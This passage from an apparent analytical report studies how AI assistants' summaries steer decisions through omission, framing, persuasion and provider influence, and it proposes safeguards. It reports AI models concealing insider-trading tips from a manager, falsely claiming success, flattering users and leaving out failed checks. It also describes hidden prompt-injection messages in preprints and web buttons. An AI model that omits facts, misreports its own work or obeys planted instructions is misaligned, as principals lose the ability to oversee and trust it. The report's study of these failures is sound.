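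A principal can roughly estimate $E$ by reviewing her last ten or twenty decisions and counting those in which she knew at least one decisive fact that hadn't come from the assistant. The billing project wouldn't count, since all four facts in front of her came from one sentence. How often she agreed with the assistant is a worse measure, because she would also approve everything from an assistant that was always right.

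### When silence is informative

An assistant that never writes a false sentence can still choose what to leave out. In economic models that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, this can't mislead a rational reader. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. The buyer wants to guess the number correctly, and the seller wants a high guess.

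If buyers guess 3 whenever a seller is silent, sellers with a 4 or 5 will disclose it. Only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 then stay silent, so buyers lower their guess to 2, and sellers with a 3 start to disclose. The guess falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 disclose as well, and buyers now take silence to mean 1. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it means that omissions can't mislead a reader who treats every silence as the worst possible news.

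Real readers are more trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a game much like this one for 45 rounds. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 disclosed it, but most senders with a 2 did not, and they benefited because receivers guessed too high when told nothing. Behaviour reached the predicted outcome only in sessions that showed everyone the true number after each round. Giving players overall disclosure rates late in the session was not enough. Principals seldom get such prompt feedback on what a summary left out. In the six experiments of *Mind The (Information) Gap*, consumers failed to distinguish information marketers had deliberately withheld from information missing for other reasons, and they judged the marketers generously even when they noticed deliberate withholding.

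Scepticism also has a logical limit when the reader does not know what the sender knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why company managers withhold news that would not affect their firms' future earnings. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe the mechanism: if investors aren't sure that a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like a manager with none.

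The same thing happens with a long agent log. Suppose a certain check goes wrong in a share $b$ of projects, and the assistant never mentions it when it does. When the check goes well, the assistant mentions it with probability $q$. The chance that the check went wrong, given that the summary is silent about it, is

$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{silence}) = \dfrac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-q)}$.

If the check goes wrong in 20% of projects, this gives:

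| How often the assistant mentions a check that went well | Chance that the check went wrong, given silence |
|---|---|
| Always | 100% |
| 90% of the time | 71% |
| 50% of the time | 33% |
| 10% of the time | 22% |

The top row is the case in which silence unravels. The bottom row is closer to an ordinary summary, which reduces hundreds of log entries to a few claims and leaves out most of what went well. There, silence raises the estimated risk only from 20% to 22%. A principal who treated every silence as bad news would never approve anything, so she has to accept nearly all of them, including the one about the balance check. Asking the assistant to state the result of a named check, good or bad, moves her towards the top row for that check.

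*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) proves that, in its model, nobody can tell from the published data alone whether a sender has dropped some of it. The reader also needs some idea of how much data the sender should have. The billing project has 1,200 accounts, so a reader who knows that total can see that a report of 1,000 matching balances leaves 200 accounts unaccounted for.

Punishing only false statements makes omission more attractive. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game in which one language model, the sender, describes something such as a used car, and another, the receiver, decides what to believe and what to check. Each claim slightly lowers the sender's score, and the sender is penalized if a reliable check contradicts a claim, but not for leaving something out. The five models tested changed their mix of fabrication,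 exaggeration and omission as claims became easier or harder to check, and models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. The game measures what models can do when they have an incentive to persuade, so it is weak evidence of what an assistant does when someone just asks it for a summary.

### A manager who knows the reporting rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can influence a rational reader even when the reader knows exactly how the sender decides what to report. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge, but the same numbers apply to a manager who approves projects.

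Of every 100 projects, 30 are sound. The manager approves a project if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it is sound. With no report, she approves none. With a perfectly accurate report, she approves 30. Now suppose the assistant reports "sound" for every sound project and for three in seven of the unsound ones:

| | Reported sound | Reported unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound projects | 30 | 0 |
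| Unsound projects | 30 | 40 |

When the manager reads "sound", the chance that the project really is sound is

$\dfrac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \dfrac{0.3}{0.6} = 50\%$,

which is just enough, so she approves 60 projects. She knows that half of them are unsound, but she can't tell which half. The assistant can't do better than this, because one more unsound project among the 60 would take her confidence below 50% and she would reject them all.

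If a share $p$ of projects is sound and the manager requires confidence $t$ to approve one, the assistant can get at most a share $p/t$ of projects approved. When 30% of projects are sound, raising the required confidence from 50% to 75% lowers this maximum from 60% to 40%, and raising it to 90% lowers it to 33%. Setting a high standard in advance therefore protects the manager even if she learns nothing more about the projects.

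At the 50% bar, the reports don't increase the number of right decisions the manager makes. She makes the right decision on 70 projects, approving 30 sound ones and rejecting 40 unsound ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had ignored the assistant and rejected everything.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The manager knows the reporting rule, including the three in seven.
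- She and the assistant agree at the outset that 30% of projects are sound.
- The assistant wants approvals whether or not the projects are sound.
- It fixes its rule in advance and can't hide or alter a result afterwards.
- The manager approves when her confidence is exactly 50%.

The fourth assumption means the assistant needn't write anything false. In the original example, the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation, and his advantage comes from choosing which investigation to run. The assistant can likewise choose a set of checks that every sound project and three in seven unsound ones will pass, and then truthfully report that a project "passed all the checks".

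The first assumption is the least realistic. A manager who took "sound" at face value would approve every project with that label, so an assistant that called everything sound would get all 100 approved. A manager who distrusted the assistant completely would approve none. The 60% figure therefore describes a fully informed reader and doesn't predict how real managers behave. A manager can learn more about the rule by following up projects after they finish. If about half of those reported sound turn out not to be, she has learned roughly how reliable that label is.

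Agents can also rerun a failing test until it passes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who reports one public test honestly but can run more tests in private and show only the good results. Private testing changes nothing in the manager's case, because she has only two options and already approves the projects that the assistant wants her to approve. If she could also approve a small trial, an assistant that had won a trial would have a reason to look for favourable results that might win full approval. The manager would suspect this and discount the reports, and Dai and colleagues show that the sender can end up worse off than if it could commit to hiding nothing. The problem disappears when the reader knows the maximum number of private tests, since the sender can then show that many results. An agent's log usually records the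 number of attempts, so it is worth asking how many runs any passing test took.

### Omissions that serve no purpose

Unlike the prosecutor, who wants convictions, an assistant that leaves out the balance check may have no goal of its own. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. Much of what earlier sections described, such as models dropping hedges from scientific findings or keeping names but losing caveats, looks like habit. This can be called *drift*, where the assistant's way of writing changes decisions without serving any goal of the assistant's.

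One way to tell the two apart is to vary what the reader already knows. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model plays a stock trader who trades on a non-public tip about a merger and is then asked whether it received such information. The manager receiving the report already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other. The model's preference for concealing the tip was higher when the manager didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even though both answers had the same payoff. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers framed the scenario, and a follow-up on the wording of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive. The experiment also tested only answers to a direct question, and omissions from a summary may not follow the same pattern.

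The principal of the billing project could adapt the idea by having the assistant summarise the log many times, telling it in half of the runs that she has already read the entry about the disabled check. If the assistant leaves the entry out for brevity, it should do so more often when told she has read it. If it is concealing the entry, it should leave the entry out less often in those runs, since hiding it would no longer achieve anything. If telling the assistant makes no difference, the omission is probably a habit that doesn't depend on the reader.

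It is reasonable to say that the assistant influences the decision in both cases, if influence means that a different summary would have led to a different decision. A map with a road missing influences where people drive in this sense, although it has no purpose. But some conclusions hold only when the assistant has a goal. If the manager raises her bar from 50% to 75%, the assistant in the persuasion example responds by passing one in seven unsound projects instead of three in seven, whereas drift would stay the same. An instruction that stops an assistant from dropping caveats out of habit should continue to work, while an assistant with a goal would look for a way around it. "Real authority" is also a poor description of drift, because the principal loses control over the decision without the assistant using that control to get anything.

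### The swap test

Whether or not there is a purpose, a principal can measure how much a decision depends on which assistant wrote the summary:

1. Choose one record and one decision, and give two assistants, A and B, the same request for a summary.
2. Have assistant A write another summary from scratch.
3. Assign readers at random to one of the three summaries and ask them all the same question.
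4. Compare the gap in approvals between A and B with the gap between the two groups that read A.

The extra group is necessary because any two groups of readers will differ somewhat by chance, even with 170 readers in each, as in the earlier reader test. The second summary from A also shows how much A's wording varies between attempts.

As in the reader test, it is best to use several projects and look at each one. In this invented example, the averages hide the effect completely:

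| Project | A, first summary | A, second summary | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 76% | 50% |
| Payroll | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Average | 60% | 60.5% | 60% |

Changing the assistant moves approvals by 30 points on each project, while asking the same assistant again moves them by 4 or 5. The principal's decisions on these projects therefore depend heavily on which assistant the company uses. The test doesn't show which assistant is better. It will also show no difference if both leave out the balance check, so it can't replace a comparison with people who read the record itself.

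Park ran something close to a swap test, but without human readers. He gave models from different companies the same 20 business dilemmas and recorded their recommendations over 50 runs for each version. In one dilemma, a factory's contamination levels are legal but rising, and the choice is to carry on and monitor them or to halt production. With neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both recommended the cautious option every time. He then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. GPT-5 mini switched its majority recommendation in 15 of 60 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. The gap was widest in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini switched in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%, although there were only nine such cases per model.

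A swap test that uses only easy cases might therefore find no difference between assistants that would disagree on harder cases. Park's test measured recommendations, so it is weaker evidence about summaries, and it used two small models from 2025. He attributes their rigidity to the companies' training, but he could test this directly only on Llama, an open model, by comparing versions from before and after such training. Rigidity is also not always a fault, since halting production when contamination is rising may be the right advice even in a financial crisis.

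### Human staff filter too, and principals can ask again

Decision-makers relied on other people's accounts before AI assistants existed. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A director who now reads an AI summary may previously have read a cover note by someone with career interests of their own. The assistant should therefore be compared with the person who would otherwise have written the summary, and a swap test can include that person's version. In the comparison of doctors with GPT-4 described earlier, raters thought the doctors' summaries left out more.

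Park argues that AI is still different, because an employer can change what staff are paid for and how closely someone supervises them, whereas the customer of a commercial model can adjust prompts and workflow but not the model's training. This is true, but customers can change providers more easily than they can replace a finance department. They can also ask the same assistant to summarise the same log 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a colleague and makes an assistant's habits easier to measure than a person's. However, a colleague who took part in the migration may mention the balance check without anyone asking. If many principals use the same provider, they may also all be missing the same things, which is less likely when each has different staff.

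Another reply is that principals can ask follow-up questions, unlike the manager in the persuasion example. This does reduce the assistant's influence. If the manager opened the full records of a random fifth of the projects reported sound, she would catch about 6 of the 30 unsound ones, and approvals would fall from 60 to 54. She wouldn't have to suspect anything first.

Questions to the assistant are less dependable. The principal has to think of them, their wording can change the answer, and the answer comes from the same source as the summary. In the authority model, being able to ask adds nothing to $E$ until she asks. For the billing project, asking would take little time. People took about two and a half minutes to look up one fact in an agent's log in the test described earlier, and the question "Did the balance check run on every account?" would have been enough.

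## Judging whether influence passes to the assistant's provider

A good question about the balance check would have fixed one summary for one principal, but the same assistant may be writing for thousands of others. Its provider decides, through training and through instructions that customers rarely see, which kinds of fact it tends to mention. The provider can also change the assistant for all its customers overnight, whereas a human adviser's habits usually affect one organisation, change slowly and become familiar to colleagues.

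People may also be less wary of an assistant than of a person with known interests. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) describes a small study in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but regarded chatbots as "neutral". However, Voitl and Roth are arguing for a position, since they advise readers to avoid AI search summaries altogether, and the study concerned news, not business reports.

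### Why a shared tilt does not average out

Suppose 10,000 approvers each decide on one finely balanced project, and half of them would say yes after reading the whole record. An adviser's *tilt* is the number of percentage points by which the adviser's summary changes the chance of approval. If every approver has a different human adviser, the tilts might vary at random around zero with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points. If all the approvers use one assistant, they share its tilt $b$, say 2 points towards approval.

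With $n$ approvers, the separate tilts change the total number of approvals by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The shared tilt changes the total by $bn$:

$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.10 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10, \qquad bn = 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 200$.

Each human adviser is about five times as biased as the assistant, but the advisers' typical effect on the total is a twentieth as large. With only 100 approvers, the effect would be 1 for the human advisers and 2 for the assistant, so the difference matters mainly at a provider's scale.

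With tilts of that size, the human advisers would still change about 800 decisions, roughly half in each direction, while the assistant would change 200. Someone who cares only about getting each project right should therefore prefer the assistant. But the assistant's shared tilt is worse when errors in the same direction add up, for example if a whole industry starts switching off old systems slightly too early.

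Human advisers' errors are not fully independent either, because those who trained at the same firms or follow the same fashions will share some of their bias. A shared bias of one point toward approval would add 100 approvals.

A two-point tilt is also nearly impossible for a customer to notice. Detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 readers in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Few customers could run such a test, and the provider may be the only party that sees enough summaries to find the pattern.

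### How a provider shapes summaries

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody seems to have measured how the update affected summaries, but an assistant that isn't candid about a user's bad plan may also be slow to mention failing accounts.

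**Hidden instructions.** Providers usually place a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. This is a clear case of a provider's instruction causing omissions, because an answer that followed it could be accurate in every sentence and still omit those sources.

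Two more incidents followed. In May 2025, what xAI called an unauthorised change caused Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI then began publishing its system prompts. In July, new instructions, including one not to fear offending the politically correct, contributed to a series of antisemitic posts. xAI said the episode lasted about 16 hours. All three changes came to light because their effects or wording were conspicuous, but an instruction to keep project summaries upbeat might never be noticed.

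The provider also sets product defaults, such as where a summary appears, how long it is and how easy it is to reach the source. Google places its AI Overviews, which summarize search results, prominently among the results. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) cites Pew Research figures showing that users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of searches that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. The two sets of searches may have involved different questions, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. But the 1% figure shows that readers rarely use the source links to check a summary.

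**Commercial arrangements.** In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. The following month Anthropic said that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertising. There seems to be no well-documented case of a payment changing the text of an assistant's summary.

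An experiment gives some idea of what could happen if one did. *GenAI Advertising* (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones or with unlabelled ones in its answers. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and rated the unlabelled version's answers more highly, but they considered the practice manipulative once they learned of it. The supplier of a company's new billing software would have a similar conflict of interest if it also supplied the assistant that reports on the migration.

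### Authors who write for the summariser

Outsiders other than the provider can also influence a summary, since assistants may treat text inside a document as an instruction. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden messages in 17 research preprints, such as a demand for a positive review only, aimed at reviewers who gave the paper to a language model. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026) describes companies that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites so that a visitor's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. These counts measure attempts and don't show how often an assistant obeyed.

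Authors can also do this openly. Search Engine Journal advises businesses to make their public facts consistent so that assistants don't confuse them with other companies. This is harmless, but a supplier could use similar methods to put its favourable results where an assistant is most likely to pick them up. The influence then passes to the source's author, and the provider matters because its safeguards determine how easily that happens.

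### Whether users follow a tilted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour, some had one that suggested text against, and a control group had none. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished texts. Participants tended to write in line with their assistant, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. Most did not notice that the assistant favoured a side.

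The assistant in that experiment used GPT-3, which is obsolete, but attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position in two newer experiments with 2,582 people on topics such as the death penalty (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. Writing with an assistant's help may commit people to the content in a way that reading a summary does not, so these results probably apply better to a principal who drafts a decision memo with an assistant than to one who only reads its report.

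*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways a provider could make a model more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Because the models were instructed to persuade, the figures show what a provider could achieve if it tried and are weak evidence about ordinary assistants.

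For an assistant without such orders, the best comparison is the history experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4o's default summaries left readers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than Wikipedia did. By the threshold reasoning used for the search summaries, a shift of that size would raise approval from 50% to nearly 56%. The two-point tilt in the calculation above needs a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations, which is plausible for an ordinary assistant, although the history result was uncertain.

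Providers test their own models for political balance. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics and scored the answers on five faults. One of these, unequal coverage of legitimate viewpoints, is close to omission. OpenAI reported bias scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models than for their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

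Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite political sides, and scored how evenly each model handled the pair:

| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A Claude model did the grading, but two competitors scored higher than Anthropic's own models, which is some evidence against favouritism. Anthropic also published its test so that others can run it.

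These tests provide little information about the billing project, because an assistant could treat the political left and right identically and still favor good news about deadlines. A score also applies only to the version and instructions tested, and each of Grok's 2025 incidents began with a change of instructions.

### Who answers for a misleading summary

German courts have gone furthest with this question. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction against Google. In January, someone had typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, which suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and unanswered letters. It had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and the article it cited did not mention the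 publishers.

Under earlier case law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages has to act once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to the overview, for several reasons:

- Google's AI had arranged and assessed the material in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Only Google could influence the algorithms.
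- People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without overviews.
- The victims could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the claims.

Google argued that users know they should check the links. The court answered that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't usually release its author from liability. It compared the AI overview to a newspaper front page, which many people read without opening the paper, and added that an overview would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link. Google repeated in a statement to The Decoder that people can verify the answers (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

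The regional court in Aachen followed Munich on 24 September. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI Mode had attributed a doctor's departure from his post to a serious criminal allegation. The court proceedings it described were real, but they concerned another former professor. The doctor had sent Google a detailed correction in August, and Google had declined to act. The court issued its order without a hearing, and Google can still challenge it.

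A Berlin court reached the opposite view on 1 June, in a case where a perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges reasoned that users understand an overview as a summary of other websites, for which Google only provides the technical framework. Grünecker, a law firm, considers this closer to how such systems work. The two courts may disagree less than it seems, because the Berlin case was a trademark dispute over an overview that repeated its sources accurately, while the Munich court relied above all on claims that no source had made.

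The law remains unsettled. Search Engine Journal, citing The Decoder, reports that Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule. It describes that case as the only one on its way to a higher court, but *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes another, in which the higher regional court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair-competition law in May and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In an earlier Frankfurt case, heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that doctors sued over a false description of an operation and lost, although Vetrugno notes that the court accepted such liability in principle.

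Germany's media regulator has also classed AI Overviews and the search assistant Perplexity as content providers, according to CNA's *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*. Google plans to appeal. In the United States, no court has directly ruled on whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers text written by a model.

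Even the Munich approach would do little about omission and framing. The court restated the rule that companies must normally tolerate true statements, including harmful ones. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. An implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and the reader is forced to infer it. The judges applied this to the phrase "sells subscriptions in a dubious way", which they said did not appear in the overviews. That is puzzling, because the screenshot reproduced in the judgment seems to end with almost those words. Still, the rule would protect most of the faults in the billing summary. For example, "99% complete" is true, and a reader is not forced to conclude that all balances match.

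If courts punish false statements but not omissions, providers will have a reason to omit more. Search Engine Journal expects assistants to hedge more and sometimes decline to answer questions about named people and companies. That would protect those people and companies, but a decision-maker who needs to know about a supplier's suspected fraud might be told less.

The people who sued were also the subjects of the summaries, not readers who relied on them. A principal who loses money because of an omission would probably have to rely on the contract with the provider. Grünecker thinks the most important part of the Munich ruling may be the expectation that a provider check a disputed answer against its sources after a complaint. A publisher can complain about a false accusation, but nobody can complain about a disabled check before learning of it.

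Vetrugno argues that responsibility will also move to boards, which can be accountable for controlling a system without understanding every output. On that view, the principal would answer for the billing decision no matter who wrote the summary.

### The argument from gradual disempowerment

The documented cases show that providers can shape what assistants leave out, sometimes by accident or through one employee's decision. They don't show a provider deliberately tilting summaries of its customers' records for profit. Principals could also lose influence without any provider gaining it.

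Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, buying and managing, and partly because they depend on human work and participation.
2. As AI systems become cheaper and better at that work, competition pushes organisations to use them in place of people. Organisations that hold back fall behind.
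3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people's remaining ways of steering them become weaker.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend money on changing the law, and AI-made culture can change what voters want.

Influence can shift this way without any AI system seeking power, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. Summaries affect the first step because people need to know what is going on in order to manage it. A principal can lose influence over a decision to a habit that the model picked up in training and nobody chose. The argument is a forecast based on general reasoning, not experiment, and its weakest point is the assumption that people won't notice the loss in time to reverse it.

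*Competition* between providers may limit this influence, because customers can leave an assistant that misleads them and different tilts partly cancel out. If five providers each served 2,000 of the 10,000 approvers, with independent tilts of typically 2 points, the net effect would be about 90 approvals, compared with 200 if one provider served them all. But tilts may not be independent. Most models in the earlier tests of scope and certainty erred in the same direction, and errors that all providers share would not cancel out.

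Open models, which customers can download and run themselves, remove some of the provider's power. The customer writes the instructions and decides whether to install updates. The provider's training still affects the model, although researchers can study those effects more easily, as Park did with Llama. A company that downloads a model also takes on the work of testing and securing it.

Audits could detect a tilt that no single customer can. An auditor can have the assistant summarise thousands of records with known contents and count whether it drops failed checks more often than successful ones, which doesn't require 9,800 readers. The auditor would have to repeat the work after each update and test the product with its hidden instructions in place. The published tests of political balance show that such measurement is feasible, but they come from the providers themselves.

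Providers also have an interest in accuracy, since businesses will not keep paying for summaries that cause expensive mistakes. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering model within days supports this. But the incentive can fail, because users may like flattery, as those in OpenAI's trial did, and customers can punish only the faults they notice.

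## Choosing safeguards for summaries that carry decisions

Customers can punish a provider only for faults they notice, so it helps to make faults easier to notice. The table lists six ways to do that, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Faults it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields for failures, unverified steps and disagreements | A few lines in the template | Omission | The assistant fills them with empty phrases |
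| Summary written from the record, not from other reports | More computing | Losses that build up between layers | The writer can still drop a fact |
| Fact-by-fact presence check | Cents per summary, plus the time to write criteria | Omission | It misses many omissions, and the list itself may lack the fact |
| Links from claims to log entries | Software and the reader's time | Fabrication and strengthened claims | Nobody opens the links, or they lead to the wrong entry |
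| Second summary from a different provider | A second contract and more reading | One assistant's habits or tilt | The two assistants share the same habits |
| Random reading of the raw record | Staff hours | All of them | Most summaries go unread, and readers miss faults |

Telling the assistant to be neutral or accurate takes even less effort, but these instructions had uneven effects in the tests described earlier and sometimes made summaries worse.

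### Fields the assistant has to fill in

A template for the billing project might have fields for accounts that are still failing, checks that did not run, and points the agents disagreed about. An assistant that would have left the missed balance check out of its summary must then either list it or write "none", which someone can show to be false by checking the log.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested summaries built on a similar idea. Medical experts wrote a template listing what a summary for a patient with heart failure must cover. One model call extracted those items from the patient's notes, and another turned them into a summary with references. Eight physicians then answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. Their accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, not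 a significant difference. The questions and the template both concerned the patient's history of heart failure, so the test reveals little about facts that a template's designers didn't think of.

A field fails most obviously when it is filled in with an answer such as "no significant issues". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method with the same problem. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report which, according to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, lists the instructions it had to follow, how well it met each one, and any uncertainties or judgment calls. Training rewards this report only for honesty, so a model that admits to a shortcut keeps whatever reward the shortcut earned. OpenAI hypothesizes that this will make the reports as honest as possible. The discussion in *Being honest in confessions is the path of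 least resistance* includes the objection that a report of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the work itself.

How often a model admits failure can also change when its provider retrains it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, using the same procedure each time and rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. An upgraded assistant with similar test scores could therefore admit a much smaller share of its failures in the failure field than the old one did, so customers should retest it.

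Two other results from Feng and colleagues are more encouraging. When models learned a polite phrase with no rule for when to use it, the phrase later appeared in 0 to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. When they learned to use it after one marker and never after another, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Giving a model the first few words of an admission also made its admissions more consistent than telling it that its answer was wrong. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the results suggest that a field starting "These checks did not run:" may work better than a general request for openness.

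A field for numbers that must add up to a total is harder to fill with empty phrases than a text field. If the summary must state how many of the 1,200 accounts passed the balance check, how many failed it and how many never had it, "some checks deferred" is not an acceptable answer. The assistant could still invent the numbers, so someone has to check the important ones against the source.

### Going back to the record

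A coordinator who can read the log doesn't depend on what lower layers include in their reports. In the experiment with relayed notes, access to the log recovered most of the loss for the two stronger models, but not what they lost by compressing the record once.

Presence checks only partly address that remaining loss, since the best automated methods caught between 25% and 37% of the omissions planted in clinical notes. Presence checks work best with the principal's own criteria for what would stop the decision. If those criteria don't include the balance check, a summary that omits it can still pass.

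Each outcome claim in a summary should link to the log entry for the action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention systems that attach the supporting tool output to each claim as the agent writes it. Matching claims to evidence afterwards is riskier, because the model they used for it was too lenient. A link can't reveal an omission, because the summary contains no claim to attach it to.

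The link also has to lead to a record of what happened rather than the agent's description of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. One participant's agent was supposed to order a pizza but also added extra food. Its trace listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

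### A second provider

Suppose two assistants each omit a decisive fact from 5% of summaries. If their omissions are independent, both will omit it only 0.25% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of omitting the fact when the other does, both will omit it 3% of the time, and the second summary will reveal only 40% of the first one's omissions.

The second case may be closer to reality. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, parts of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, and compared which facts they kept. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families. Their choices only weakly matched what human experts considered important. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may differ, but the larger and more recent models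 in the study agreed most with GPT-4o-mini.

The models' stated priorities were a poor guide to what their own summaries contained, so asking a model which topics matter can't replace comparing summaries. It could be more useful to have the second assistant read the same log, without seeing the first summary, and list every reason not to switch off the old system. The company would also have to be willing to send the log to another provider.

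### Whether readers use what they get

Most of these safeguards give the reader more information, so their value depends on whether people act on it. Warnings are the cheapest test of this. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of invented tissue samples with advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, 175 students got different information about the AI's accuracy:

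| What participants were told | Errors on the samples where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically clear, and only in the later part of the assisted task. A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in a second experiment with 198 people. In a third experiment with 243 people, however, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice (32% errors with the warning and 35% without). The error rate was 4% among people who had no AI advice. The warning had a modest benefit afterwards, when participants worked alone.

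Participants could see each sample, so a warned person only had to look more carefully. A principal who reads "AI can make mistakes" under the billing summary has nothing to check it against. A more specific warning, such as "this assistant left out a failed check in 3 of the last 59 summaries we read", would probably help more. The first experiment is a reason to state the error rate rather than the success rate.

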